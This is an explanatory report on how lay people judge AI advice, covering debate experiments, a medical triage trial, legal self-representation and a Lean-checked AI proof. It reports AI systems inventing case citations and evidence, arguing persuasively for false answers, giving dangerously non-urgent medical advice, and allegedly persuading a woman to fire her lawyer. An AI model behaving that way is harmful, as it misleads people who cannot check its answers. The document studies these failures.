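Debate also helped in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why accuracy began below 50%. Just over half of the gain only brought them up to 50%, the level of guessing.

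After people read a debate, their confidence was a fairly good sign of their accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled judgements from people who only read a debate with judgements that others made before discussing it in groups. Of these, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. The group discussions did not raise accuracy further.

But people would have done far better on these questions by accepting an AI's direct answer. Carro and colleagues asked five commercial models the questions before showing the models any debate, and the models got between 85% and 93% right. Debate is more useful when there is reason to distrust an AI's direct answer, which is the situation debate's inventors had in mind.

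In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested conditions closer to ordinary use of an AI assistant. They asked 192 people questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat with an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

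People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the overall benefit was not significant. Always copying the AI's answer would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments significantly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. But it also made the probabilities people gave for their final answers less accurate.

Questioning the AI helped some people too. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 cases in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the AI to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions.

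### Skilled advocates and false balance

A capable AI can write a convincing case for the wrong side. One claim in Si and colleagues' study was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins. The argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader could see that the two arguments disagreed, but not which one contained invented evidence.

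When Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided, the most common approach (42%) was to compare how convincing the two sides were. This makes readers vulnerable to good rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved judges' verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

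Better models could make this worse. In another 27% of the explanations people gave Si and colleagues, they said that both sides had supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it had been given, which was a useful sign that there was little to say for that side. A newer model might argue well for either side, and people would lose that clue.

False balance can occur even when every statement is accurate. DeepSeek V3 could use up to 250 words to argue each side of an exam answer, however likely that answer was to be right. If an assistant gave the woman with the skipped heartbeats equally long cases for and against a harmless cause, she might think the odds were even. A better case against a harmless cause would tell her how likely the alternatives are and what would make them more likely. If it mentioned fainting, she could consider whether she had fainted.

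### When the second side is worth its cost

Three of these experiments let us estimate how accurate an AI must be before a one-sided case helps people more than a two-sided one. The table gives the share of judgements people got right. For Rahman and colleagues, it combines sessions where the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer and sessions where the adviser disagreed. Their debates always had one right side and one wrong side, so the debate result does not depend on the AI's accuracy.

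| Experiment | One side, AI right | One side, AI wrong | Both sides, AI right | Both sides, AI wrong | One side is better if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% | 35% | 73% | 56% | 60% of the time |
| Palod and colleagues | 75% | 42% | 68% | 53% | 61% of the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 37% | 70% | 70% | 70% of the time |

The thresholds are rough, because the groups were small and people might respond differently to an AI that was usually right. But they suggest that adding an argument against the answer lowers average accuracy when the AI is right 80% or 90% of the time.

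That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to about 94%, using the figures from either Si and colleagues or Palod and colleagues. The harms could easily be that unequal for the woman with the skipped beats. An assistant that is right 90% of the time should therefore give her the case against its reassuring answer, though it would do better to leave out the opposing case when answering a quiz question.

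## Home medical decisions: a trial with 1,298 people

In the exam experiment, people judged a finished answer to a question someone else had written. A person with symptoms at home also has to work out what to ask and which facts to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process. People who consulted an LLM chose no better course of action than people who used whatever method they liked, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Yet the LLMs could nearly always name a relevant condition when given the full case.

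### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain bleed. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case could point to.

The participants, all adults in the UK, each read up to two scenarios, written as though the symptoms were their own. They chose an action and named every condition they thought relevant to the choice. Their list counted as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, even if it also included wrong ones.

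The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three LLMs or to a control group. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
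|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The LLMs alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but fewer than 34.5% of the people using them did. In the control group, 47% did, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. People with an LLM chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. All groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended.

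The result for actions matters more for people's health, because someone who follows advice to go to hospital is no worse off for forgetting the name of the suspected condition. The LLMs neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened users' choice of action, though the trial could have missed a difference of a few points. The LLMs themselves were also much worse at choosing actions than at naming conditions. They chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, so even a user who described everything and followed the advice exactly would often have done the wrong thing.

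### What users left out

The LLMs almost always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but they mentioned one in only 66–73% of their conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to decide what to mention. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the LLM's likely answers. People describing their own symptoms might do better because they can feel them and have more at stake, or worse because they have no written summary to refer to.

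The LLMs also made mistakes. In two conversations, the LLM started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One LLM recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who gave GPT-4o symptoms of the same brain bleed and got opposite advice. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice could have been fatal.

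Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes in wording had such a large effect. Doctors treat a sudden headache that is the worst of someone's life as a warning sign of a bleed, so the first description was more informative, but a lay user has no reason to know that. The second person also couldn't have spotted the mistake by reading the reply, because a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light sounds like a migraine to most people.

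### Choosing among the suggestions

Even when an LLM mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. Extra wrong conditions weren't penalized, so someone who listed every condition the LLM mentioned would have scored 66–73%. Users actually scored about half that at best, so more right answers were lost when users wrote their final answers than during the conversation.

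On average, the LLMs suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If users had picked from the LLMs' suggestions at random, about 34% of their choices would have been correct, so their own judgement added roughly 4.7 percentage points. Their accuracy would have been far higher if they could have recognised the correct suggestions.

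The same figures can be used to estimate discrimination roughly. In 100 conversations, the LLMs would make 221 suggestions, 75 right and 146 wrong. Users would list 133 conditions, 51 right and 82 wrong. If all of those came from the LLMs, users would have kept 68% of the right suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 12 points. The estimate is rough because users could also list conditions the LLMs hadn't mentioned. "Wrong" means only that a condition was missing from the doctors' list.

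Users had little basis for their choices. One explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some information and later using it to test the conditions the LLM suggested. Lay users can sometimes steer the conversation away from an LLM's mistakes, as a few did here.

### Why test scores did not predict this

The LLMs' test scores were poor predictors of how well users did in this trial. Bean and colleagues gave the LLMs 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The LLMs mostly reached the usual pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, an LLM scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

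Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for people. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each LLM, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the figures for human users. The simulated patients also named relevant conditions in different scenarios than people did. A developer who tested an assistant only on simulated patients could easily conclude that it was ready for the public.

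### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three LLMs they tested are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the LLMs in the trial already named a relevant condition in nearly every case. More knowledge would therefore do little to help users identify a relevant condition unless newer assistants are also better at getting information from users and helping them choose.

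The AI's diagnoses do improve when it interviews the user first. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most assistants do. The other four interviewed the user first, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. Versions that followed a doctor's standard questions included the right diagnosis among their top five 77.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions.

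Those accuracy figures come from people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and they measure the accuracy of the chatbot's list of five possibilities. The study is good evidence that interviews reduce errors caused by incomplete descriptions. It doesn't address errors caused by poor choices, because Breda and colleagues did not test whether users could tell which of the five possibilities was right.

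AI assistants do not reliably ask patients questions before giving advice unless they are told to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test that sent four scripted complaints to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a short instruction told the models to ask about urgent signs first, this did not happen in any conversation.

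One script began with a misspelt message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The patient later said they had diabetes, had skipped their insulin and were breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and only one did when given the instruction. All three did better when the first message was "chest hurt", which sounds more alarming. Four scripts are too few to show how often this happens, and no real patients took part.

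Newer products can also misjudge urgency. In a 2026 evaluation described by Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's health service, ChatGPT Health, recommended care within 24–48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when friends or family had played down the symptoms. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to how researchers set up their tests, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

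Asking users about their preferences may have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's replies broke a requirement that participants could see on the screen, such as a one-week deadline for fitting a lock.

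| | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions first | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 |

The questions made people accept more of both kinds of reply and spend less time reading them, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a wrong reply if the mistake was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% if it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood, so they see less need to check. If the same happens when an assistant asks about symptoms, its advice could become more accurate but its remaining mistakes harder to catch. The gain in accuracy would usually outweigh that drawback, which is a strong reason for an assistant to ask for missing facts.

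Other recent studies report how people felt about assistants that ask questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres and colleagues (2025) found that people rated such an assistant more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, found that people felt readier for a doctor's appointment after using a chatbot that prepared them in a structured way than after using a basic one. Given the results of Bean's trial, such ratings should not be treated as evidence of better decisions.

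In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot before an appointment received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests, in line with the chatbot's advice. The chatbot was cautious about medication, but other models varied widely in their caution. According to the paper, this variation suggests that the caution reflects developers' choices more than medical evidence. A patient who saw only one chatbot's advice would have no way of noticing the developers' influence.

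These results show progress on the first loss, at least when developers build the assistant to interview people. They don't show whether users of current models make better decisions, because none of these studies scored users' final choices against a right answer. A trial in China comes closer to Bean's design. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it aimed to recruit 6,360 lay people to diagnose short cases with either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry contains no results.

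### Trusting wrong answers and missing right ones

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) found that people trust AI medical answers too much. Bean's participants might seem to have trusted AI too little, since they often failed to use correct suggestions. Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had an LLM answer them too. Four physicians judged 56% of the AI's answers to be of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy.

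Three hundred lay people then evaluated a selection of the answers in three experiments. In the first, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, without knowing the source, they rated the AI's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which could have been harmful.

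The doctors' answers were easy to match because they were short forum replies, averaging 47 words, and some were hard to follow or full of typing errors. "Low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. People may have noticed some difference in quality, since only the accurate AI answers clearly beat the doctors'. Even so, an answer that physicians doubted could look as good to a lay reader as one from a doctor.

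Shekar's participants rated how good a single finished answer seemed, while Bean's usually had to choose among several possible conditions. Trusting the LLM doesn't help with that choice, because the same LLM suggested all of them. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the skipped heartbeats that the cause could be harmless extra beats, an overactive thyroid or a more serious rhythm problem. She could find all three explanations convincing and still not know which one applies to her.

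People may then choose whatever fits their expectations. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults advice labeled as coming from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible than the AI's, but matching common sense mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. Accurate but surprising advice lost credibility, especially when the stakes were high, as when someone with chest discomfort was told they probably had acid reflux. A reader who judges this way will reject some correct advice and accept wrong advice that sounds obvious.

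People with medical training seem to get more from AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an LLM made 46 physicians who assess skin conditions more accurate overall, although they sometimes relied on it when it was wrong. The comparison with Bean's participants is imperfect, because these physicians did not have to describe a case to the LLM and risk leaving something out.

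Users who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones can both trust an LLM too much and miss out on its benefits. A rough estimate for Bean's trial is that, per 100 conversations, users kept 82 wrong suggestions and dropped 24 right ones. If they had trusted the LLM completely, they would have kept those 24, but also another 64 wrong ones.

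## Legal advice: acting on what sounds like a lawyer

Many people who ask an assistant about the law have no lawyer to check the answer with. In *The 2022 Justice Gap Study*, the Legal Services Corporation (2022), which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affect them. They sought help with only a quarter of these problems. Of those who had left a problem without seeking help, 46% mentioned concerns about cost, and surveys of legal needs have long found that many people don't recognise a legal problem as legal. When people do ask for legal aid, the organisations that the corporation funds turn away 49% of eligible requests. In England and Wales, about 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional support, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Regulation and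 standards not designed with AI in mind*.

Without an AI, these people would often get no advice, so even an imperfect answer could leave them better off. That depends on whether they act on it and whether anyone catches the mistakes.

### Rating advice without knowing who wrote it

In *Objection Overruled!*, a CHI 2025 conference paper, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how willing people in the UK were to act on legal advice. They prepared 18 short cases in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from a British legal forum on Reddit. For each case, GPT-4o and one of three lawyers each wrote a one-paragraph answer. In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each.

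| Experiment | Author shown | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50 people) | No | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| 1 (50 people) | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |
| 2 (78 people) | No | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |

People who were not told who wrote the advice were significantly more willing to act on the LLM's than on the lawyers'. The preference was small, but it appeared in both experiments. Among people who were told, the difference was not significant, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than the first group did. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people feel they ought to trust a lawyer over a machine, but the statistical evidence that telling people the author made a difference is weak.

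In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an LLM had written each answer. They rated a lawyer's answer as more likely to be a lawyer's than an LLM's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. So people can tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but this would help them choose good advice only if they knew which author was more reliable.

None of the experiments measured whether the advice was right. The preference for the LLM could have been a mistake or good judgement.

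The LLM's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so length doesn't explain the result. The LLM's language was more complex, averaging 72 on a readability index where 60 already counts as very difficult, while the lawyers averaged 57. People may have taken complexity as a sign of quality, but this is a guess, because Schneiders and colleagues did not vary complexity separately.

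Some details of the answers may also have mattered. Three of the LLM's 18 answers opened with a phrase such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. The paper prints three of the LLM's answers in full, and all three end by suggesting professional help, compared with only one of the matching lawyers' answers. "Acting on the advice" may therefore have partly meant seeing a solicitor, which is easy to feel confident about.

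The lawyers were also frank about weak points. In one case, a landlord had agreed to a tenant's dog and then pointed to a "no pets" clause. The lawyer set out an argument for the tenant but called it "a hard argument to make". A tenant who felt less confident after reading that would have understood the advice correctly.

### What people on Reddit did with the advice

The participants in those experiments had nothing at stake. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts in which people described using an LLM for their own legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions. In 77% of the posts, people had used AI to draft something, such as a letter to a landlord or a court filing.

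Only 17.3% mentioned checking the advice independently, for instance with another model, an authoritative source or a professional. Fifteen people (9.8%) had compared several models, one of them by making the models "argue with each other". Separately, 30 people (19.6%) had asked Reddit about the advice while the replies could still affect what they did. Owens and colleagues don't report how much these groups overlap, but at least 63% of the posts mentioned no check.

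As with Goldman's experts, a second model's agreement may mean little. Asking Reddit has a different problem, because most of the replies came from people who were not discussing the law. About 95% of the human reactions were in technology forums, where 11% discussed the substance of the problem and supportive reactions outnumbered sceptical ones by 579 to 399. In the legal forums, 66% discussed the substance, and sceptical reactions outnumbered supportive ones by 26 to 4. (Another LLM sorted the reactions, with spot checks by two researchers in law.)

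The outcomes people reported varied with whom they were up against. The table leaves out posts that involved no opponent and posts by professionals.

| Opponent | Posts | Favourable outcome | Adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Company or institution | 68 | 45.6% | 2.9% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Individual with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% | 6.5% |

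The remaining posts in each row reported no clear outcome. The samples are small, so the difference between 50.0% (nine of 18 posts) and 25.8% (eight of 31) could easily be due to chance. Still, one would expect such a difference, since an opponent's lawyer can spot a bad argument and has a strong reason to look for one.

A good outcome is also weak evidence that the advice was right. Several people said that a formal, lawyer-style letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a letter that cited relevant law. Even many such successes would prove little about the advice, because a letter can get results when the recipient cannot check it either.

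Posts like these can show what sometimes happens when people use AI for legal advice, and how it happens. One person nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because an AI had invented the court's address. Another, who was facing eviction, described how ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income. We can't tell from the posts how often AI advice succeeds or fails, because people may be more willing to write about a victory than an embarrassing loss, some posts may be disguised advertising, and nobody verified the outcomes.

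The figures for checking are uncertain too. Some people may have checked the advice without mentioning it. But everyone in the sample posts on Reddit, so the study probably overstates how many AI users in general ask an online community. The survey by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab drew its sample to match the UK population on characteristics such as age and gender, and few of its chatbot users had relied on a chatbot alone. Complete dependence on AI may therefore be rarer than the Reddit posts suggest, although people who consult a second source don't necessarily check the first against it.

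Owens and colleagues conclude that people usually act on AI advice because it reads like a lawyer's and reassures them. This is plausible and fits the preference Schneiders and colleagues found. But a post that doesn't mention checking rarely shows why its writer trusted the advice, and neither study separated the effect of lawyerly language from that of everything else in the answer.

### Why a real source may not settle a legal question

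Legal answers are harder to check than simple facts such as the population of Brazil. A real court decision can be useless because a later court overruled it, it comes from another jurisdiction, or it concerns a different point. Internet Cases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm* describes a bankruptcy debtor who gave a US court citations he had got from AI. One was to a decision that had since lost its legal force, another did not support anything close to what he claimed, and a third was to a case that did not exist. Searching for the case's name would reliably reveal only the last of these faults.

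Statutes raise the same difficulty, as in one of Schneiders and colleagues' planning cases. A council refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence in their chosen colour and told them to put up a basic timber one. GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply. It cited two planning Acts from 1990, including section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act, as the source of the council's power to enforce such conditions.

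Suppose the homeowner looks up section 106. It exists, so the citation passes the easiest test. The section deals with binding obligations that landowners take on, usually by agreement with the council when they want permission for a development. A builder might promise to include affordable homes. The homeowner has made no such agreement, so the section is irrelevant. But it mentions restricting how land is developed or used, and a lay reader could easily take that as confirmation.

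The lawyer's answer depended on a rule that GPT-4o had not mentioned. A fence needs no planning permission if it meets the requirements of a 2015 order, which concern its height, not its colour or material. The homeowner could have read every provision GPT-4o cited without learning this. They would also have to check that the order applied to them, since it covers only England and the question asked about "UK law". The lawyer also warned that colour and material might matter in a national park or conservation area, or for a listed building.

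If the lawyer is right and no exception applies, a homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build, and nothing that happened afterwards would reveal the mistake.

### Tests that assume a lawyer asked the question

The homeowner's question left out the height of the fence and whether the house was in a protected area, which lawyers know to ask about. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the usual tests of legal AI hide this problem because somebody with legal training has already prepared the questions. That person has kept only the relevant facts and made clear what stage the case has reached.

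Lou and Shin call this preparation "lawyering", which people without lawyers have trouble doing for themselves. A high score on a prepared question therefore shows roughly the best a model can do, and an ordinary user may get a much worse answer. Lou and Shin want researchers to test models on the kind of questions that people without lawyers ask, with mistaken ideas about the law and with facts missing or buried in a long story.

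Another case from Schneiders and colleagues contains a mistake of this kind. Someone wrote that their father had received a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer worked out that the writer probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. GPT-4o repeated the wrong name and described an offence of causing an unnecessary obstruction, which fitted the writer's story.

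Lou and Shin's own experiment only weakly supports their argument. They added either a typing error every two to four words or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions, and three small, older OpenAI models generally did worse. But few people make that many typing errors, and current models may cope better.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, offer better evidence. They had 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes, then describe it from memory to a legal assistant and ask whether the claims would succeed. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, in descriptions of similar length. The sample is very small, and people describing their own disputes would not have to memorise the facts first.

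When researchers gave three advanced LLMs questions that lacked essential facts, the models told the user about the missing facts in only 4–7% of cases. In 34–41% of cases they simply predicted the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues then told ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to ask for missing facts before predicting the outcomes of 432 real cases. Asking generally helped, but predictions were still about 24% worse on average, in relative terms, than when the models had a complete account from the start. Even the best models often misjudged whether they had enough information. The loss could be greater with real clients, because an LLM played the client in this test, and simulated patients got better results than real people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial.

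Lou and Shin also worry that better models will widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because the models excel on well-prepared questions, which lawyers can supply. That is possible, but neither paper tracks the gap from one generation of models to the next.

### An appeal that rested on false citations

In July 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled against a man who had represented himself and relied on AI in a dispute over his mother's estate. He was challenging a lower court's decision to accept her will and put his sister in charge of the estate. Judge Brian Furuya explains in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (2026) that six of the eight legal citations in the man's opening brief were defective. Two of the cases did not exist. The other faults included misstated rules, misrepresented facts and cases that did not support the principles he cited them for.

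The man told the court he had used AI-assisted research tools, and he admitted at a hearing that he had done nothing to verify the citations. He also had not looked at the court's free guides for people without lawyers. Searching for the case names would have shown that two of them were invented, but he would have had to read and understand the cases to find the other faults.

He also stood by his claims after his sister's lawyers pointed out the errors. The court struck out the defective citations, found no valid authority left to support his arguments, and upheld the lower court's decision. It ordered him to pay his sister's costs and the part of her legal fees caused by the false citations. Because he lost for want of valid authority, the ruling doesn't show whether a competent lawyer could have made a good case for him.

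Arizona holds people without lawyers to the same standards as lawyers, but the court took his lack of training into account when it chose the penalty. Furuya acknowledged that people without lawyers often lack easy access to legal databases and may not know that AI invents cases. The court also welcomed AI as a possible help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, provided they make sure that every case is real and accurately cited, which the fence example suggests is hard for them to do.

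A lawyer must explain a case to the client and may be liable for bad advice, but here the man bore the consequences of the AI's mistakes. Yet consumers expected a lawyer to oversee the advice that AI gives, according to research for the regulator of legal services in England and Wales, described in Legal Futures' *LSB exposes "expectation-reality gap" with legal AI*.

Other courts have treated such mistakes differently. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges were not imposing large fines on people without lawyers. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August a California appeal court ordered a couple who had no lawyer to pay their opponents' legal fees over invented authorities and quotations.

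Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about legal documents that contain material invented by AI. In mid-July 2026 it held 1,751 cases worldwide, 1,208 of them in the United States, according to Furuya's opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of the US cases involve people without lawyers. Lawyers account for the other 40%, so legal training doesn't prevent the mistake if nobody checks. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI in court documents without trouble.

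### More people suing without a lawyer

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that, across about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found small increases where lawyers are cheap or readily available, at 2.5 percentage points in contract cases and 0.5 in intellectual property. In social security appeals, where the law caps representatives' fees, the share without a lawyer fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. One would expect this pattern if people turned to AI mainly when they could not get a lawyer.

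The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a similar study for overlooking other causes, such as the economy, and for relying on software that claims to detect AI writing. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI drafting in two kinds of case where the rise was especially large and, after allowing for false alarms, found them in only 13.9% of the newer complaints not written on standard forms. That could undercount AI use, since people can use AI for advice and still write the complaint themselves.

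MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that lawsuits have increased but success in court has not. Even with a low success rate, some people may be winning claims they would otherwise have dropped, while many others may be wasting time and money on hopeless ones. To find out whether AI leaves people better off than no help, researchers would need a trial like Bean and colleagues', but for legal problems.

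Some people use AI to check their lawyer's advice, which Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) lists among the common uses in JUSTICE's survey. This could expose a careless lawyer, but it could also turn someone against good advice. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

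## A mathematical proof that no one can read but a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. Lay people struggle to judge legal arguments because they lack the training, but even expert mathematicians could not judge this proof by reading it.

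The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain it. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Yet the next day, the communities that maintain the Lean checking software and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

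### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally leave out steps that other experts can fill in. De Toffoli and Duede explain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a formal proof instead spells out every rule, definition and inference, so a machine can check it without anyone having to understand it.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is a simple example. If next(n) means the number after n, then 1 is next(0), 2 is next(1) and so on. Addition needs only two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b). The proof takes five lines.

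| Line | Why the checker allows it |
|---|---|
| 1. 2 + 0 = 2 | First rule |
| 2. 2 + 1 = next(2 + 0) | Second rule, because 1 is next(0) |
| 3. 2 + 1 = 3 | Line 1 put into line 2; next(2) is 3 |
| 4. 2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) | Second rule, because 2 is next(1) |
| 5. 2 + 2 = 4 | Line 3 put into line 4; next(3) is 4 |

The checker tests whether each line of the proof follows from the rules and the lines before it. If a line read 2 + 1 = 4, the checker would reject it, however well someone argued for it.

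Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language whose rules are much richer than these. Lean's front end turns what a person or an AI writes into a fully explicit form, and a small core program called the kernel checks the result. Only the kernel's check counts, so a step that breaks the rules fails whether the author was brilliant, careless or dishonest.

### What a layperson still has to trust

A checker can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but the statement may not mean what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post shows a short piece of Lean code that looks like the theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. This makes the formal statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and therefore impossible to prove. A different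 mistake could make the formal version of a famous problem easy to prove.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

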